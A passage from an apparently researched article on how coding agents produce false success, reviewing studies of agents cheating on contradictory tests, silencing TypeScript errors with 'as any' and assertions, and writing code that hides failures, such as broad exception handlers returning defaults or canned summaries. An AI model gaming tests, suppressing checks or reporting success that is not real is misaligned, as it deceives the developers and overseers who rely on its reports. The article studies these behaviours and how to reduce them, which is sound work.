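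Better tests reduce the pressure in some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9. In the compiler task it grew by 25 points, which they attribute to the difficulty of meeting many conflicting demands at once. More tests help when an agent can do the work but doesn't know what is missing, and don't help much when the work is beyond it.

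A harness can also offer the agent an honest way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests from real projects fell from 54% to 9%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A binding check could offer the same option by adding a third outcome, "disputed", to "finished" and "stopped at the limit". Somebody would have to read the disputes, including unfounded ones that let an agent avoid a hard task. But an agent that found a real error in the tests, as one apparently did in Endoh's benchmark, could report it without the run counting as a failure.

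## Evidence from working code bases and from developers

In the cheating benchmarks, researchers knew where to look because they had planted the opportunities to cheat. In an ordinary project, they can only examine what the agent leaves behind. Escape hatches are easy to study because they stay visible in the code, and researchers have counted them in TypeScript projects on GitHub.

### Three ways to silence one error

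Suppose the shop's program looks up a customer and sends a receipt:

```ts
const user = users.find(u => u.id === id);
sendReceipt(user.emailAddress);
```

If no customer matches, `find` returns `undefined`. With `strictNullChecks` on, the compiler therefore reports that `user` may be undefined. To repair the fault, an agent has to decide what the shop should do about a missing customer. It can also make the error disappear by rewriting the second line in any of these ways:

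```ts
sendReceipt(user!.emailAddress);            // non-null assertion
sendReceipt((user as User).emailAddress);   // type assertion
sendReceipt((user as any).emailAddress);    // any
```

The exclamation mark tells the compiler that the value isn't missing, `as User` tells it that the value is a user, and `as any` turns off type checking for the value. The compiler accepts all three without proof, but none of them changes the resulting JavaScript, so the program still crashes when the customer doesn't exist. `as any` is the most damaging because it also stops the compiler from catching a misspelled field name, which it would still catch after `user!` or `as User`.

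An escape hatch, which tells the compiler to skip a check, doesn't always hide a fault. The programmer may know something the compiler can't work out, such as that a value is never missing. Sometimes the task also leaves no alternative. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 added type checking to two old JavaScript code bases and had to resolve 633 type errors without changing what the programs did. This meant they could mark a real bug but not fix it. They told the compiler to ignore an error in 409 places on average, and the paper counts only 26 of those as avoidable.

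### Counting `any` in pull requests

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared the escape hatches in agents' pull requests with those in people's. The data came from a collection described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which covers five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study started with 5,080 human pull requests and 33,596 from agents, which were all the agent pull requests in the collection from projects with more than 100 stars, in every language.

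A pattern-matching program first narrowed these to pull requests that changed a TypeScript file and involved types in their code or description, which left 1,083 from agents and 655 from people. GPT-4o then judged whether each was really about types, and a second GPT-4o agent reviewed the decision. This left 545 from agents and 269 from people.

The agents' pull requests added an average of 2.16 uses of `any`, compared with 0.24 for people's. This ninefold difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues report a standardized difference of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. The average is therefore not typical, because some pull requests must have added a great many uses while many others added few or none. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, but Copilot removed more than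 it added.

Agents used more of nearly everything related to types than people did. Their pull requests had an average of 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced type features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people. The count includes safe features as well as assertions. One possible reason is that the agents were writing more new TypeScript, which would give them more occasions to write `any`. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the size of a change or the kind of task.

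*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares both size and task across all languages in the same collection. Agents and people changed about the same number of lines, with medians of 90 and 88. This counts against size as the explanation, although the type-related pull requests may differ. The tasks were less alike, with 43% of agents' pull requests adding features, compared with 28% of people's. New features need new declarations, which much maintenance work does not. This could account for part of the ninefold gap, but it would be surprising if it accounted for all of it.

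A more serious doubt is that the human figure may be too low because of missing code. Pham and Ghaleb found that the collection lacked detailed commit data for the human pull requests and had to fetch it from GitHub. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, a study of code that hides failures, also found no usable human code changes in the collection. Lee and colleagues don't mention fetching any. They must have had some human code, since they counted its type features, but any pull request with missing code would have counted as adding no `any` and lowered the human average. It should be possible to check this in their published data.

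### Whether agents put compiling first

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". The developer William Ong reports the same behavior from work in an existing code base, where models kept falling back on `any`. The code then compiled and the task looked done.

The conclusion may be right, but a count of `any` in finished code can't establish it. A researcher would need session logs that show agents adding `any` in response to compiler errors to see them choosing compilation over soundness. A pull request doesn't show whether the agent ever ran the compiler. In the Evil Martians runs, agents ran it in only one TypeScript run out of ten. If the agents in this study were similar, many of these uses of `any` were in the first draft and weren't responses to an error message. A model may write `any` because the surrounding code does,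 because it was common in its training data, or because the data comes from another service and nobody has declared its type.

These two uses of `any` affect false success differently. An agent that answers an error with `any` hides a fault the checker reported, which lowers k, the chance of a proper repair in the earlier formula. An agent that writes `any` from the start lowers t instead, because the checker has less to check. Ong's remedy of having the model define its types before it writes any logic addresses the use of `any` from the start, but may do little about its use in response to errors.

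### Accepted, but by whom?

The study's most surprising result is that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests and only 25.3% of people's. Lee and colleagues suggest that projects may be letting type problems through. They also report the share rejected, which changes the picture:

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Neither | Accepted, out of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
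| Agents | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% | 52% |
| People | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% | 91% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Nearly three quarters of the human pull requests had no recorded outcome, and among those that did, people had a much higher acceptance rate than agents. It is odd for so many to be undecided, because other studies found few pull requests still open. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found only 6.9% of its 33,596 agent pull requests still open, and 6,135 of the 6,618 human pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data were closed. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects merged 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests and 82.8% of people's. The claim that agents' TypeScript is easier to get accepted therefore probably reflects missing outcomes.

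A pull request may also be accepted without anyone examining its types. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of the agent opening them. Encore defended escape hatches on the grounds that a reviewer can search for `as any`. Many of these changes may have had no reviewer, in which case only an automatic rule would have caught an `as any`.

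### Repairs in one company's code base

After an agent submits a pull request, the project's later history shows how much of the code needed fixing. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a study from the Taiwanese company Pegatron, found that repairs became more common after a switch from Claude Opus to a local GLM model. It covers two four-week periods from May to July 2026. It counted a commit as a repair if the message contained "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". As printed, the rule would also match "debug" and "dispatch".

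| Model | Repairs among Python commits | Repairs among TypeScript commits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 20 of 48 (41.7%) |
| Local GLM | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) |

Under Opus, the gap between the languages is 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. If the true rates were equal, roughly 44% of samples of this size would show a gap at least this large. Three more repairs among the 48 TypeScript commits would have nearly closed the gap.

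Under GLM, the gap is 23.5 points, with a margin of error of about 11.5. The paper says that neither gap is statistically significant on its own, but this one clearly is by the usual test. That test treats each commit as independent evidence, yet about 70% of the commits in the GLM period belonged to runs of three or more consecutive repairs, and the longest run had 58. A few hard-to-fix problems in the Python code could therefore have produced much of the gap.

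The paper attributes the difference to TypeScript's compiler, but a script ran both that compiler and mypy, a type checker for Python, before the developer could push code to the shared repository. The explanation would hold only if the agent ran TypeScript's checker more often than mypy during its sessions or if the Python code had lower type coverage, and the paper measures neither.

The kinds of repair don't fit the explanation well either. Of the 275 repairs in the GLM period, across all languages, the paper classes 20 as syntax or type errors and 29 as misuse of libraries and other code, such as importing from a path that doesn't exist. Even if all 49 had been in Python, leaving them out would lower Python's repair rate only to 83%, still far above TypeScript's 63%. Most of the repairs were to faulty logic, which type checkers rarely detect. However, the paper sorted repairs by keyword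 and put those without a matching keyword under logic, so some type errors may have ended up there.

A stricter checker can even increase the number of repairs counted. In one of the paper's examples, mypy rejected a variable that could hold either a dictionary or a list, and the fix was to declare both types. The commit counted as a repair even though the program's behavior did not change.

The Python code also ran on servers, while the TypeScript code mostly ran web pages. One Python fault sent traffic between two internal services through an outside proxy, because a library had automatically picked up a network setting. No type checker would catch that, and code for a web page would seldom run into it. Finally, all the commits came from one developer, the paper's first author, who knew what the study was meant to test. The switch from Opus to GLM also changed the harness, which makes the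 models hard to compare but doesn't explain the gap between languages within one period. The main worry about that gap is that the two languages were used for different jobs.

### Code that hides its own failures

An agent can also write code that conceals a fault without any escape hatch. Suppose the shop gets its delivery charges from an outside service:

```python
def delivery_charge(country: str) -> int:
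    try:
        return fetch_charge(country)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the service is down, the shop delivers for free and nobody sees an error. The broad exception handler, `except Exception`, catches almost any error, including those caused by the agent's own mistakes. If `fetch_charge` uses a field name that no longer exists, Python would normally stop with an `AttributeError`, but here the function returns 0. An agent that tests its work by running the program gets ordinary output and an exit code of zero, so it can report success without knowing about the error.

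DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, repeatedly saw agents write code that hid failures from users when it built more than 15 applications with five agents and app-building tools in late 2025. In a journal app, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real key for an outside AI service, so every request failed and the app showed the user a ready-made summary beginning "Today was a good day". In another version, the error appeared only in a developer console, while the screen stayed at "Generating…". DAPLab concludes that agents prioritize code that runs over code that is correct, but it doesn't report how often they did this.

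Parris tried to measure it with a scanner that looks for such patterns. It compared 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 human files of the same languages and similar sizes. Problems with exception handling were the largest difference, with 263 in the agents' files and 185 in people's. These are the findings that the scanner rated as serious, per file:

| Language | Agents' files | People's files |
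|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Python | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| TypeScript | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The agents' TypeScript had less than half as many serious findings as their JavaScript, but this may not be an effect of types, since people's TypeScript also had fewer and the agents' Python had the fewest of all. The numbers are also unstable. In a pilot with 600 files, agents and people were about level in Python, and people did worse in TypeScript because a single file supplied 22 of their 32 serious findings. Parris designed the scanner around the idea that agents conceal failures, and it can't distinguish accidental fallbacks from deliberate ones, which can be good design, such as returning a standard picture when a customer has no photo.

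Tests often miss these faults because they rarely make an operation fail. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python and found that tests most consistently left out error handling. For the worst-covered constructs, tests missed 86% of the code in Java and 81% in Python.

Type checkers vary in how much they can help. Neither mypy nor TypeScript's compiler tracks which errors a function can raise, so both accept a handler that discards them all. To handle the missing customer, an agent could write `sendReceipt(user?.emailAddress ?? "")`, which sends the receipt to an empty address. This passes TypeScript's strictest settings, and a search for `any` won't find it. Java's compiler requires programmers to handle certain errors, but it accepts an empty handler. In Go, a function returns its error as an ordinary value. The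 compiler rejects a program that stores that value in a new variable and never uses it, but it allows the programmer to discard the value by assigning it to an underscore.

Rust goes furthest. A function that can fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the program can't use the value without saying what happens in the other case. Love, in *How Rust’s Compiler Catches What Coding Agents Get Wrong*, argues that agents therefore can't forget such cases. They can still handle them badly:

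```rust
fn delivery_charge(country: &str) -> u32 {
    fetch_charge(country).unwrap_or(0)
}
```

This compiles without a warning and also makes delivery free when the service is down. Its one advantage over the Python version is that `unwrap_or` replaces only the errors that `fetch_charge` returns, so a wrong field name inside `fetch_charge` would still stop the build. In Python, the broad handler hides that mistake too, unless somebody runs a type checker. The Rust compiler can thus keep an agent from hiding its own type errors behind a default value, but it can't check whether zero is a sensible delivery charge.

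A linter, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, can flag broad exception handlers in Python and empty ones in JavaScript. Adding a linter to the checks that code must pass would probably reduce this fault more than changing languages would. Invented default values are harder to catch automatically because they look the same as sensible ones.

### What developers report

Developers who use agents every day disagree about whether type checks help. The most detailed complaint comes from Ronacher, who added type checks to the agent's loop in the summer of 2025 and got worse results. The agent would get its TypeScript running before checking the types. By then it had built on its mistakes, and it sometimes used up its context window on repeated attempts to fix them. Checking after every edit used even more context. Connecting the agent to a language server was no better, and plain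 compiler error messages worked better than the server.

Models had more trouble when types were complicated. Some TypeScript libraries define types that depend on other types in elaborate ways, and Ronacher found that models guessed at what these types meant and then made changes that didn't help. In Python, the models had trouble with errors from any checker other than mypy. They didn't have these problems with Go, because its types are simple and its compiler enforces them.

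Love has had the opposite experience with Rust, whose compiler gives the agent specific errors before anything runs. Love also values Rust's requirement that a `match` statement cover every possible case. If the shop's orders can be paid or shipped and an agent adds "refunded", any `match` that doesn't cover the new case will fail to compile. This helps when an agent changes one file and forgets another, although a `match` with a catch-all branch still compiles.

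These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Ronacher objects mainly to errors that arrive late, and in Rust or Go those errors have to arrive before the program runs. They do disagree about complexity. Ronacher credits Go's success partly to its simple types, while Love reports that agents cope well with Rust's, which are far from simple. Good error messages could explain this, as could the choice of tasks, since neither account describes doing the same work with and without the checks in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

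Accounts like these are good evidence that something happens. Ronacher's is more persuasive because it goes against his own preference for typed languages. It also describes a mechanism, late errors, that others can test. But such accounts are much weaker evidence of how often something happens or whether it helps on balance. A developer remembers when the compiler caught a subtle bug, but doesn't know about false reports of success that nobody discovered. Impressions of speed can also be wrong. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* cites a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when they had become slower.

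The pull requests that Lee and colleagues studied and Ronacher's tests all date from before August 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since then. Ronacher's worry about context is now less serious. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the later models in the Pegatron study, can take in a million tokens at once. With Opus, 99.3% of the input came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, so keeping old error messages in the conversation cost little. Irrelevant errors can still distract an agent that has more room, as Pyrefly's developers found in 2026.
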